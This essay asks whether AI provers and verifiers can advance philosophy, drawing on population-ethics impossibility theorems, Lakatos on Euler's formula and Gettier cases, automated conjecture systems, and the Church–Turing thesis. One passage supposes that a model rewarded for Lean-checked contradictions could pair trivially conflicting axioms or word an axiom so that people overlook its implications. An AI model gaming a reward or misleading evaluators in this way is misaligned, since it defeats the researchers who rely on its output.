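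*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) encodes a single round of the argument in Isabelle/HOL. It assumes that A+ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. Someone who wants to stop the argument at the first round would make the last of these assumptions. With transitivity added, the software proved a contradiction. Without transitivity, it found a model in which all three assumptions are true.

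So anyone who denies that B is better than A has to give up a premise, and the proof doesn't determine which. Each choice has a drawback. Someone might say that adding a person improves an outcome only if her welfare is above 50. Then A+ is worse than A, because each of the 100 extra people counts as a loss of 10, or 1,000 in total. But adding five people in agony at −100 would count as a loss of 150 each, or only 750 in total, so it would be better to add them than to add 100 people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Larry Temkin and others have considered giving up transitivity instead. But then, whichever of the three populations someone chose, another would be at least as good, and usually better.

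The proof restricts what a person can reasonably believe. The two premises about populations, transitivity, and the claim that A is better than B can't all be true, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100%. For someone who is 90% sure of each claim, they add up to only 40%, so she must become more doubtful. She can raise her doubt about each claim to 25%, or put nearly all the extra doubt on one of them. A verifier can show that she has made a mistake somewhere, but not whether she can find it by intuition.

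The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a more general result in 2000. As *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) summarises it, every complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. These include the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, and the conclusion that one population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off. The proof shows that principles ruling out all six would lead to a cycle of populations, each better than the next. Theorems like this are a form of philosophical progress because they show that a theory people hoped for doesn't exist.

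### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Philosophers who use a verifier face the same problem that Hansen's team found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, where the code didn't match the paper. *Mathesis* (2025) notes that translating ordinary mathematics into formal language introduces errors, and that researchers lacked a fine-grained way to assess the translations. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, used Lean to check proofs written by language models, but relied on a person to check that the premises and conclusion matched the original problem. Formalisation took much longer than they had expected.

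In philosophy, the translation may also have to settle something the philosopher left open. In a 2026 talk, Benzmüller presented three questions about Gödel's argument that he and Scott hadn't been able to answer, and suggested that AI might help. Benzmüller (2026) recounts in *Proofs Without Nominals* that proofs followed within a day but seemed to depend on naming individual possible worlds. The software allows this, but the modal language of Gödel's argument has words for "possibly" and "necessarily" and no names for particular worlds. The proofs might therefore have established results that held for the translation but not for the argument itself.

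Benzmüller, working with Claude, wrote a program to detect such steps and found proofs that avoided them. Gödel held that a conjunction of positive properties is positive, for "any number of summands", and the new proofs applied this to a conjunction of no properties at all. Everything satisfies an empty list of conditions, and in a world without a God-like being, everything is also not God-like. Not being God-like would therefore count as such a conjunction and be positive. A verifier could not have detected that Gödel's "any number" shouldn't include zero, but Benzmüller thought this use of it too trivial to be convincing. He required at least two different properties and was able to answer the questions again, although one variant also needed a change to another definition.

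Parent and Benzmüller found that their three statements are consistent if only strict betterness is transitive, and they offer this as a less extreme solution than giving up transitivity altogether. But this weaker rule doesn't help if we apply it directly to the three populations. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the first premise. The software can find a consistent model because the encoding ranks possible worlds and allows the same population to occur in several of them. One world in the model it found without any transitivity even contains both A and A+, because the encoding doesn't say that they exclude each other. That omission is harmless, since a model with three separate worlds also exists, but the proposed solution depends on ranking worlds rather than populations.

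Even so, attempting a translation can be useful. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, hope for tools that would turn ordinary arguments into logic and expose equivocations. One of their sample premises is that there could be a physical duplicate of a person that isn't conscious. "Could" might mean that we can imagine such a duplicate or that one is really possible. If the next premise uses "could" in the other sense, a formaliser must use either one symbol for both, which makes the argument valid but one premise doubtful, or two symbols, which makes the argument invalid. A good tool would show the philosopher both versions and let her decide.

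### Searching for new impossibility proofs

Some people propose using AI to search for new impossibility proofs in ethics, because a verifier could mark these, unlike most philosophical work.

The idea has a precedent in social choice theory, which studies how to combine or extend preferences. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) describes a program that takes a list of axioms about ranking sets of objects and checks every combination of them for contradictions. Twenty axioms have about a million combinations. A review, *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), reports 84 results from this search, including a well-known theorem and some new ones that specialists had missed. But people supplied the axioms, so the program did not have to identify which ones were worth considering.

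A language model could propose the axioms as well. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025) built a loop for mathematics in which a model proposes conjectures, tries to prove them in Lean, and is given its earlier successes before trying again. A similar loop for ethics would need few new components.

Early attempts in ethics were weak. One advocate of the idea asked Claude for a new impossibility proof in each of three sessions. The first proof showed that being uncertain between moral theories doesn't avoid Arrhenius's theorem. This is true but fairly obvious, because the theorem still applies to any ranking of all populations that a person reaches by taking her uncertainty into account. In the second, the conclusion simply followed from a definition. The third, about how an AI agent ought to behave, was a special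 case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. A commenter who had used language models for formal philosophy found them surprisingly bad even at the parts that looked mathematical, and suggested that they had been trained on much more bad philosophical reasoning than bad mathematical reasoning. The advocate didn't say which version of Claude wrote the proofs, so they are little evidence about the models of late 2026.

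More recent models have done better on questions that people had already made precise. In October 2026, a group of Claude Opus 5.5 agents run by Björn Lindheim helped refute a conjecture in an earlier version of Benzmüller's paper and answered several of its remaining questions within days. These were questions about which formal statements follow from which, and AI's success in mathematics is a good reason to expect it to keep answering questions like these.

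AI's success in mathematics is a much weaker reason to expect AI to find the next theorem like Arrhenius's. Mathematics students regularly write harder proofs than the ones that matter most in ethics. The difficult part is finding axioms that people believe and that nobody suspected were in conflict. A model rewarded for every contradiction that Lean accepts could simply combine "all lives have equal value" with "some lives have more value than others".

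A developer could do better by asking people how likely they think each axiom is before they see the theorem. If four axioms can't all be true, their probabilities can add up to at most 3. A model would therefore earn a high reward for proving a conflict between four axioms that people rate at 90% each, since those ratings add up to 3.6. It would earn nothing for four axioms rated at 50%. The ratings would measure part of what makes an impossibility proof interesting, and Lean could check that the axioms conflict. But this reward would also encourage a model to word an axiom so that people overlook what it implies.

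## Lakatos and the method of proofs and refutations

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that only finished mathematics looks like a series of clear definitions and certain proofs. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), the first part of a dialogue between a teacher and his students, describes mathematics as growing mainly by criticism. People guess, try to prove the guess, look for counterexamples, and then revise the guess, the proof and often the concepts. Philosophers do much the same when they test an analysis against thought experiments. If Lakatos is right, mathematics and philosophy are more alike than they look, and AI that is good at mathematics may have practised some of the skills that philosophers need.

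### A proved theorem with counterexamples

Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that V − E + F = 2 for many polyhedra (solids with flat faces), where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof for all polyhedra. In the proof, we imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber.

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The cube now gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, so we have to show that the flat network always gives 1.
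2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time, starting from the outside. In a suitable order, each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

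Within about two years Simon Lhuilier had published counterexamples. A cube with a cubic hollow inside it has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Cauchy's first step fails for both, because we can't cut out one face and stretch the rest flat without tearing it.

### Three responses

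Some mathematicians defended the theorem by denying that these objects were polyhedra, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. One student says that a polyhedron is a surface, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. Another student then joins two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) along an edge, which makes a single surface with 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and the first student has to add another condition to the definition. To exclude the picture frame, he requires that through any point in space some plane cuts the solid in a single polygon. The picture frame fails this condition because every plane through a point in the middle of the frame cuts it in two places. Lakatos took the condition from a paper that Ernest de Jonquières published in 1890. A student jokes that they should define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, and Lakatos notes in a footnote that a mathematician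 had suggested this too.

The second response, exception-barring, accepts the counterexamples and restricts the claim. *Proofs and Refutations (II)* describes two ways to do this. One is to list exceptions, as in "all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels". But nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, and Lhuilier's list missed the joined tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel noticed twenty years later. The other is to retreat to safe ground, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That claim is true, but it leaves out many solids that fit the formula. An L-shaped block, for example, isn't convex but gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

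The teacher prefers a third response, lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that failed and making it a condition of the theorem. He calls a polyhedron "simple" if we can stretch it flat after removing a face, and claims that the formula holds for all simple polyhedra. A student refutes this with a small cube sitting in the middle of a larger cube's top face, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This time the second step of the proof fails. The top of the large cube is now a ring-shaped face, and the first line drawn across it adds an edge without dividing the face in two, so the total becomes 16 − 25 + 11 = 2. The teacher therefore adds a second condition, that any line drawn across a face must divide it.

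The second condition also explains why the picture frame needed mitred corners. Without them, the front and back faces are rings, and the frame gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. It then fits the formula by accident, because the two rings cancel the effect of the tunnel.

The two conditions came from the proof, and people probably wouldn't have thought of them just by looking at cubes. They also led to a more general rule. If no face is a ring, each separate surface adds 2 to the total and each tunnel subtracts 2. This gives 2 for the cube, 4 for the hollow cube and 0 for the frame, so the rule covers the monsters as ordinary cases. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, credit Henri Poincaré with proving the revised formula in 1895. His work relied on homology, a way of counting holes using algebra, which mathematicians have since used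 to prove theorems about far more than polyhedra.

### The same moves on the analysis of knowledge

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

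A monster-barrer could say that Smith was never justified, because his belief that Jones would get the job was false and nobody can be justified in believing something false. But then a woman who trusts a railway timetable would be unjustified on the one day it contains a misprint, although she has the same reasons as on every other day. One could also define "justified" as whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, but that would make the claim true by definition and therefore useless, as in the joke about polyhedra.

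Someone who prefers to list exceptions could say that justified true belief is knowledge unless the person reasoned from something false. This handles Smith's case. But suppose that Henry is driving through a district full of fake barns, which look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real one. He believes it is a barn, and he doesn't seem to have reasoned from anything false, but many philosophers deny that he knows. One could restrict knowledge to beliefs whose evidence guarantees their truth, but this leaves out almost everything that people ordinarily know.

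Lemma-incorporation is harder because it needs a proof to examine. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Gettier and Justified True Belief*, philosophers before Gettier had more or less assumed the analysis without defending it. But we can reconstruct an argument for them. Being right by luck isn't knowledge, and justification rules out being right by luck, so a justified true belief is knowledge. Gettier's Smith case shows that the second premise is false. If we make that premise a condition of the analysis, knowledge becomes justified true belief that isn't true by luck.

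This produces a new concept, which philosophers have tried to make precise. One proposal is that the belief must be "safe", meaning that it couldn't easily have been false. Smith could easily have had nine coins, and Henry could easily have looked at a fake barn, so neither belief is safe. But a true mathematical belief couldn't have been false at all, so it is always safe, and someone who believes a theorem because of a textbook proof with two errors that cancel out doesn't seem to know the theorem. A defender of the proposal can reply that the way she formed her belief could easily have led her to a false one. The defender then has to say whether she formed it by "reading a textbook", which is usually reliable, or by "reading this faulty proof", which isn't.

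### Where the parallel breaks

The parallel holds well up to this point. In both cases a counterexample refuted a general claim, people argued about whether to redefine a word or revise the claim, and examining the reasoning suggested a new concept. The refutations also lasted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that almost all epistemologists agree that Gettier refuted the traditional definition of knowledge.

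But the two sides in the dispute about polyhedra agreed about much more. De Jonquières accepted the count of a picture frame's vertices, edges and faces, and objected only to calling it a polyhedron. The corresponding fact in Gettier's case is that Smith doesn't know, and people can judge that only by intuition. Most philosophers share the intuition about Smith, but they are more divided about Henry, and researchers have run experiments to find out who shares which intuitions.

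Mathematicians could also replace the concept they started with. Once they had homology, it no longer mattered much what "polyhedron" meant, because the new concept was worth having under any name. A philosopher who replaces the concept of knowledge with a neater one will be told that people wanted to understand knowledge itself. She could reply that the new concept is more useful, but she would need something like Poincaré's theorem to show this, and no proposed repair has had that kind of success. More than sixty years after Gettier's paper, philosophers still have no agreed analysis of knowledge.

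### Feferman's objections

The logician Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, admired much of Lakatos's work but thought it explained only a small part of mathematics. Lakatos studied just two episodes in detail. The second also began with a theorem of Cauchy's, that if an infinite sum of continuous functions exists everywhere, it is continuous too. The series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … is a counterexample, since its graph rises in a straight line and then suddenly drops. In 1847 Philipp Ludwig von Seidel found the hidden assumption that the same number of terms gets close enough to the sum at every x. This series needs more and more terms as x gets closer to the drop. Mathematicians now call the assumption uniform convergence and use it constantly.

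Feferman agreed that this was real progress, but noted that Lakatos credited Seidel with discovering the method, which leaves the growth of mathematics before 1847 largely unexplained. He added that concepts such as the group organised large areas of mathematics without anyone first refuting a faulty proof. Most mathematicians, he said, work far from disputed foundations and stop guessing when they find a proof. In number theory, nobody since Euclid has been seriously confused about what the whole numbers are.

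Lakatos partly answers some of these objections. He said he was describing how informal mathematics grows, and he accepted that criticism might not improve proofs in mature theories. Even in number theory, mathematicians have adjusted definitions to suit theorems. Many once counted 1 as a prime, but then 6 factors into primes as both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, so prime factorisation is not unique. Excluding 1 solves this, and looks a lot like monster-barring. But it is a small adjustment to a subject whose basic objects were never in doubt, so Feferman seems right that settled mathematics is different.

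*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) uses the history of Euler's formula to argue that a proof checked by Lean can still be about the wrong definitions. The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work showed that this is true. But the paper goes too far when it claims that the definitions behind interesting theorems are never shown to be free of problems. Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2, had a clear meaning for centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. A verifier would also have helped with Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula. Anyone writing it in Lean would have had to define "polyhedron" and would then have got stuck trying to prove that every polyhedron with one face removed can be stretched flat. They would still have had to choose which concept to introduce next.

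Feferman's last objection, the most important for the comparison with philosophy, was that Lakatos's method isn't special to mathematics, since it would describe any process of reaching convictions rationally. This is a reason to think that mathematicians and philosophers share a method of criticism, but a shared method can't explain why mathematicians keep reaching agreement and philosophers don't. Feferman thought Lakatos had left out mathematicians' standards for when a proof is adequate, and philosophers have no equally effective standards.

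### Programs that criticise their own conjectures

In her 2007 thesis, *A Computational Model of Lakatos-style Reasoning*, Alison Pease tested whether a computer could follow Lakatos's method. Her program, HRL, ran several copies of HR, a program that makes conjectures, and had them respond to one another's conjectures. Suppose one copy proposes that every even number is the sum of two primes, and another gives 2 as a counterexample. The first could exclude 2, restrict the conjecture to a kind of number for which it works, or define its terms so that 2 doesn't count. HRL showed that programmers could make Lakatos's responses to counterexamples precise enough for a machine, though the program still depended on HR's hand-written rules.

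In 2025, automating the full cycle was still partly a plan. *In Reverie Together* (2025) reviews ten years of TxGraffiti, a program that generates conjectures, and describes how it might be combined with a prover and a "Pessimist" that searches for counterexamples. People were still doing much of that work.

Aggarwal and colleagues built such a system and tested it on Euler's formula. They gave it surfaces made of triangles, some like spheres and some with a tunnel, each described by tables showing which triangles, edges and vertices touch. One agent proposed formulas built from the tables' dimensions and two standard quantities calculated from the tables. It earned its largest reward when a prover could prove a formula, and a small reward for longer formulas. A sceptical agent tried to stop it by controlling which surfaces the first agent could see.

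The full system found a statement connecting V − E + F with the number of tunnels, as defined in homology, although nobody had given it either expression. Such statements were rare, but about 12.7% of the system's proved statements contained at least one of the two expressions. This fell to 7.0% when the agents got no reward for provability and to 5.9% without the sceptic. The formula-fitting software alone produced 750 statements, and none contained either expression.

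This is good evidence that proof and criticism can steer a program towards valuable concepts that nobody directly rewarded. But people had chosen the tables, and Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing how much can be learned about shape from such tables was itself a breakthrough. The system also rediscovered a concept already known to be valuable, which made its success easy to judge but provides little evidence about whether it could find a new one.

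Other recent systems use parts of the method. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) has language models guess a counterexample and then prove formally that it works. *MECA* (2026) comes closer to lemma-incorporation, because its agents revise a conjecture together with partial proofs and a list of remaining obstacles. It has produced 100 precisely stated open problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, models attacked published conjectures, and some of their answers relied on extreme cases, such as a single-vertex graph, that the mathematicians had probably meant to exclude. The models often noticed this and, without being asked, used exception-barring by suggesting amendments that would rule the case out.

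A developer could set up a similar contest about knowledge, with one model proposing analyses and another inventing cases like Gettier's. It would probably produce more analyses and counterexamples in a day than philosophers have in sixty years. But somebody would have to decide whether the person in each case has knowledge, and no prover can do that. If a third model decided, the contest might settle on an analysis that fits that model's intuitions perfectly, and philosophers who don't share those intuitions would have no reason to accept it.

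## Philosophical questions that became mathematics

People once argued about infinity, chance and calculation in much the way they still argue about knowledge. Mathematicians now prove theorems about all three, so a philosophical question can sometimes become one with a checkable answer. But in each case somebody first had to find a definition worth reasoning about, no proof could show that the definition was the right one, and part of the original question stayed philosophical.

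### Infinity

In a dialogue published in 1638, Galileo gave arguments both for and against the claim that there are more whole numbers than square numbers. Squares make up a tenth of the numbers up to 100 but only a thousandth of those up to a million, so there seem to be far fewer of them. But we can pair every whole number with its square, 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on, and leave nothing out on either side, which suggests that there are equally many. Galileo's spokesman in the dialogue concludes that "equal", "greater" and "less" don't apply to infinite quantities.

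Two finite collections have the same size if we can pair off their members, and a finite whole is always larger than any of its parts. These two principles conflict for infinite collections. In the 1870s Georg Cantor extended the pairing principle to infinite collections and gave up the principle about parts. This was a philosophical choice, and no proof forced him to make it. Mathematicians have since built consistent theories of size that keep the principle about parts, although these theories require an arbitrary choice to settle some questions, such as whether there are exactly as many even numbers as odd ones.

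Cantor's definition would have been much less interesting if all infinite collections had turned out to be the same size. In 1874 he proved that they don't, and in 1891 he published a simpler method, the diagonal argument. Suppose someone claims to have a list that pairs every whole number with a decimal between 0 and 1 and leaves no decimal out. It might begin:

1. 0.**5**142…
2. 0.3**3**33…
3. 0.71**8**2…
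4. 0.000**5**…

We can now write down a decimal that isn't on the list. We choose its first digit by looking at the first digit of the first number, its second by looking at the second digit of the second number, and so on. If the digit we look at is 5, we write 4. Otherwise we write 5. The digits in bold are 5, 3, 8 and 5, so the new decimal begins 0.4554. It differs from the first number in the first place, from the second number in the second place, and so on down the list. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, but one form always ends in repeating 0s and the other in repeating 9s, so a decimal made of 4s and 5s has only one form.) If we add the new number to the list, the same method produces another that is missing. No list is complete, so there are more decimals than whole numbers.

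Cantor also conjectured that no collection is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the decimals, which is known as the continuum hypothesis. Kurt Gödel showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't disprove it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it either. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is definitely true or false. One well-known argument that it is comes from a 1967 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel, according to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021). Kreisel appealed to a stronger logic, in which one can talk about all collections of things of a given kind. If the axioms of set theory are stated in that logic, the hypothesis can't be true on one reading of them and false on another, though nobody can tell which it is. Critics reply that the idea of "all collections" is itself in doubt. Someone who thinks that infinite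 sets don't exist can also accept Cantor's proof as a derivation but deny that it describes anything.

### Probability

Ann and Bob stake 32 coins each on a game of chance, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They have to stop when Ann has won two rounds and Bob one. One traditional answer was to divide the coins in proportion to the rounds won, which gives Ann about 43. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed the problem in letters and agreed that she should get 48.

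Pascal reasoned that if Ann won the next round she would take 64 coins, and if she lost it the players would be level and could take 32 each. So she is sure of 32 and has an even chance of the other 32, which is worth 16. Fermat imagined them playing two more rounds, which would always be enough to finish the game. Bob wins the game in only one of the four equally likely outcomes, so Ann should get three quarters of the money.

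The arithmetic is easy, but it was hard to see that a fair division depends on what could still happen rather than on what already has, and that one can measure this by counting equally likely outcomes. People who divided the coins 2 to 1 did their arithmetic correctly but had a different idea of what they were supposed to calculate.

In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov gave the subject its standard axioms:

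- No event has a negative probability.
- The probability that something or other happens is 1.
- If no two events on a list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite.

Mathematicians have proved many theorems from these axioms, but the axioms don't determine what a probability is. Shares of the Earth's surface obey them too, since no region has a negative share, the whole surface has a share of 1, and the shares of regions that don't overlap add up. Some people think a probability is how often something happens in the long run, and others think it is how confident a person should be. Both can accept the axioms and still disagree about whether the Riemann Hypothesis has a probability before anyone proves it. Bayes' rule holds on both views, but only someone who takes the second can use it to work out how much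 AI's theorems should raise her confidence that AI will be good at philosophy.

Even the list of axioms is open to dispute. The third axiom rules out a lottery that draws one whole number, with every number equally likely. If each number has probability 0, the probabilities add up to 0 rather than 1, and if each has the same positive probability, they add up to infinity. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that such a lottery made sense and rejected the part of the axiom about infinite lists. Most mathematicians keep that part because it is so useful, which is a good reason but doesn't show that de Finetti was confused.

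### Calculation

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the decision problem as the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a method that could determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given formula in a basic system of logic is provable. If someone had found one, logicians could have recognised it without defining "method". But to show that no such method exists, one has to prove something about every possible method, which requires first knowing what counts as a method.

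The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists what logicians meant by an "effective method". The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, produce its result in finitely many steps, and be something a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without any insight or ingenuity. This is clear enough for most purposes, but "without any insight" is too vague to use in a proof.

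One tempting definition of the functions a person can calculate by rule, that they are the primitive recursive functions, had already failed. Primitive recursive functions are built from very simple ones by certain kinds of repetition, and they include addition, multiplication and powers. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rule but that isn't primitive recursive. Nobody tried to save the definition by monster-barring, which would have meant denying that a person can calculate Ackermann's function.

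In the mid-1930s Alonzo Church proposed two wider definitions, which he and Stephen Kleene proved equivalent. Gödel thought the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a 1935 letter from Church. The logician Emil Post complained that Church had hidden a hypothesis that people needed to keep testing by presenting it as a definition.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, started instead from a person doing a calculation, which was then a common job. He argued that a few limits apply to anyone who does it:

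- She writes symbols in the squares of a sheet of paper, and uses only finitely many kinds of symbol. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
- She can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- She can move her attention only a limited distance in one step.
- What she does next depends only on the symbols she is looking at and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter.

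When she adds 58 and 67, for example, she looks at the 8 and the 7, writes 5 and remembers to carry 1. She then looks at the 5 and the 6, adds the 1, and writes 12. At each column she needs only the two digits and whether she is carrying, so a table with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rows covers every case. A machine that follows the same table will get the same answer. Turing argued that a simple machine, which reads and writes one square of a paper tape at a time, can imitate any calculation within these limits.

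Turing argued that a note made of symbols on paper could replace the person's state of mind, which might otherwise seem to be more than a row in a table. The person could stop after every step, forget everything, and come back later, as long as she left a note explaining how to continue.

Turing then used Cantor's method to solve the decision problem. Every machine has a finite description, so we can list them all. Some print digits forever and others get stuck. If a machine could identify the ones that get stuck, it could go down the list of the rest and print the first digit of the first one's number, changed, then the second digit of the second one's number, changed, and so on. It would print digits forever, so it would have to be on that list, but its number would differ from every number printed by a machine on the list. So no machine can identify which machines get stuck. Turing also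 showed how to write, for each machine, a formula that is provable exactly if the machine prints a 0 at some point. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore determine which machines ever print a 0, and from that which ones get stuck. Since no machine can do that, no machine can solve the decision problem.

A verifier could check this proof, but it is a proof about machines. To conclude that no person could have such a method either, we need the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by following exact rules. Turing admitted that all arguments for this thesis are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

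Gödel found Turing's argument completely convincing, and later called his analysis correct beyond any doubt. He had earlier dismissed Church's definition, which Turing then proved picks out exactly the same functions as his own. Church had found a correct definition without a good argument that it was correct. Turing supplied the argument by breaking calculation down into features that readers could recognise from their own experience. This was an impressive piece of philosophy, and a proof that the two definitions agree would not have replaced it.

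Gödel still thought Turing had overlooked that a mind keeps developing as it is used, and so might have no limit to the number of states it can reach. Whether people can do things that no Turing machine can is a separate question from what they can do by following fixed rules, and it is still philosophical.

### How to prove that a definition fits

Almost all logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis. Every serious attempt to define calculation by rule has picked out the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample. This agreement didn't satisfy Kreisel, because the definitions might all share the same systematic error. He also devised the squeezing argument, which can come close to proving that a precise definition fits an informal idea.

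Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, explains how it works. We look for one precise condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal idea to apply, and another that is clearly necessary. For example, every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. This doesn't settle who is tall, because many men are between five and seven feet. But if we can prove that everything meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, nothing falls between them, so the informal idea must coincide with both.

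Kreisel applied this to valid arguments in a simple formal language with words such as "not", "and", "all" and "some". Informally, an argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, whatever the other words mean and whatever things exist.

1. If we can derive the conclusion from the premises by the standard rules of logic, the argument is valid. Each rule obviously preserves truth.
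2. If the argument is valid, no reinterpretation about whole numbers makes its premises true and its conclusion false. "Some things are F and some things are G, so some things are both" fails this test, because F could mean "even" and G could mean "odd".
3. If no reinterpretation about whole numbers does this, we can derive the conclusion by the standard rules. This is a theorem, and it follows from a proof that Gödel published in 1930.

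An argument is therefore valid exactly when we can derive it, and exactly when it has no counterexample in the whole numbers. The informal idea of validity was vague about which things might exist, but that vagueness doesn't affect which arguments are valid.

Smith warns against claiming too much for the squeezing argument. Before studying logic, people have several different ideas of what makes an argument valid. These ideas don't settle whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, or whether a contradiction implies that the moon is made of cheese, as the standard rules allow. Someone has to settle these questions before the squeezing argument can be used, and other logicians have settled them differently. The argument shows only that we can stop refining an idea earlier than we might have expected.

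In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith applies the method to calculation. A Turing machine's program is a set of exact rules, so a person could follow them to calculate whatever the machine computes. To state what every calculation by rule must satisfy, Smith starts from Turing's limits, but he thinks Turing was too strict in assuming a fixed tape, since people add extra pages and throw old ones away. He therefore needs looser limits that are still tight enough to prove that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation within them. In *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar G. reject his argument and also claim that the thesis is false because human minds can do more than any Turing machine.

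Another objection is that a squeezing argument isn't really a proof. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, points out that only the part about precise concepts is mathematical, and that we still have to accept a link between those concepts and the informal one. Urquhart (2001), in *The Church Thesis*, outlines a related strategy that starts from axioms the informal idea clearly satisfies. It has the same gap, because somebody has to accept the axioms. Chow is right, but the method can still be a big improvement. It replaces one difficult judgement, that a definition fits exactly, with two that may be much easier, and a theorem proves the rest.

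It would not help much with knowledge. Everyone agrees that a person can know something only if it is true and she believes it. Perhaps everyone would also agree that she knows whatever she has just proved carefully from things she can see in front of her. But Smith's lucky belief in Gettier's case, Henry's belief about the barn, and most of what people ordinarily claim to know meet the first condition but not the second. No theorem could prove the two conditions equivalent, because they plainly differ.

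### What a verifier could have marked in 1935

If a developer in 1935 had wanted to answer the decision problem with a modern language model and Lean, they could not have used Lean to reward the model for choosing the better concept of computability. Lean would have accepted correct theorems about primitive recursive functions as readily as theorems about Turing machines. The developer could instead have asked Gödel, the best available expert, but he would have given Church's definition of computability a low score, although it was correct.

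AI systems can now prove things about almost any precise concept that people give them. This is good evidence that they could have proved Church's and Turing's definitions equivalent, but only weak evidence that they could have written Turing's analysis. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* observes that physicists mostly don't need philosophy, because the philosophical work that created their field set its boundaries. Similarly, a model can prove theorems in set theory indefinitely without having to decide how Galileo should have compared the number of squares with the number of whole numbers.

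The evidence has some value because mathematics can help people choose between definitions. Ackermann's function ruled out primitive recursion as a definition of computability, and a squeezing argument needs a theorem to show that a sufficient condition for an informal concept covers the same cases as a necessary one. Mathematics helps most where people agree which cases the concept covers, as they agreed that Ackermann's function is computable.

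### The questions left behind

Bertrand Russell remarked in 1912 that once people can have definite knowledge about a subject, they stop calling it philosophy. If he was right, philosophy's poor record is partly an effect of how people label questions. Suppose philosophers in 1600 had 100 questions, and 30 of those questions later became part of mathematics or science, where people answered them. Someone who looks at philosophy today will see 70 unanswered questions and may conclude that philosophical questions can't be answered, even though 30 of the original 100 were.

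Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) gives probability and decision theory as its main example of this kind of progress. People went from having no concept of probability to detailed theories of rational belief and choice, and then found reasons to think those theories were wrong or incomplete. Dai finds it surprising that humans can do this at all, and suggests three explanations. Almost every kind of mind might be capable of philosophy, evolution might have produced the ability as a side effect, or humans might have been lucky.

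If almost every kind of mind can do philosophy, AI probably can too. But Dai also describes an intelligent agent that can't. It relies on Solomonoff induction, which considers only hypotheses that a computer program could express. If the world contained something that no program could reproduce, the agent could never believe this, because it initially gave the possibility zero probability. It might still predict what it saw as well as any human, so its test scores might not reveal the mistake.

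A commenter on Dai's post made Russell's point, and another asked how many new fields had left philosophy in the previous 30, 100 or 150 years. One person answered that none had in the last 30 years and arguably none in the last 150. Others proposed psychology, mathematical logic, and the theories of utility and subjective probability. The answer depends heavily on when a field counts as having split off, but Turing's paper shows that at least one important philosophical question became mathematics during those 150 years.

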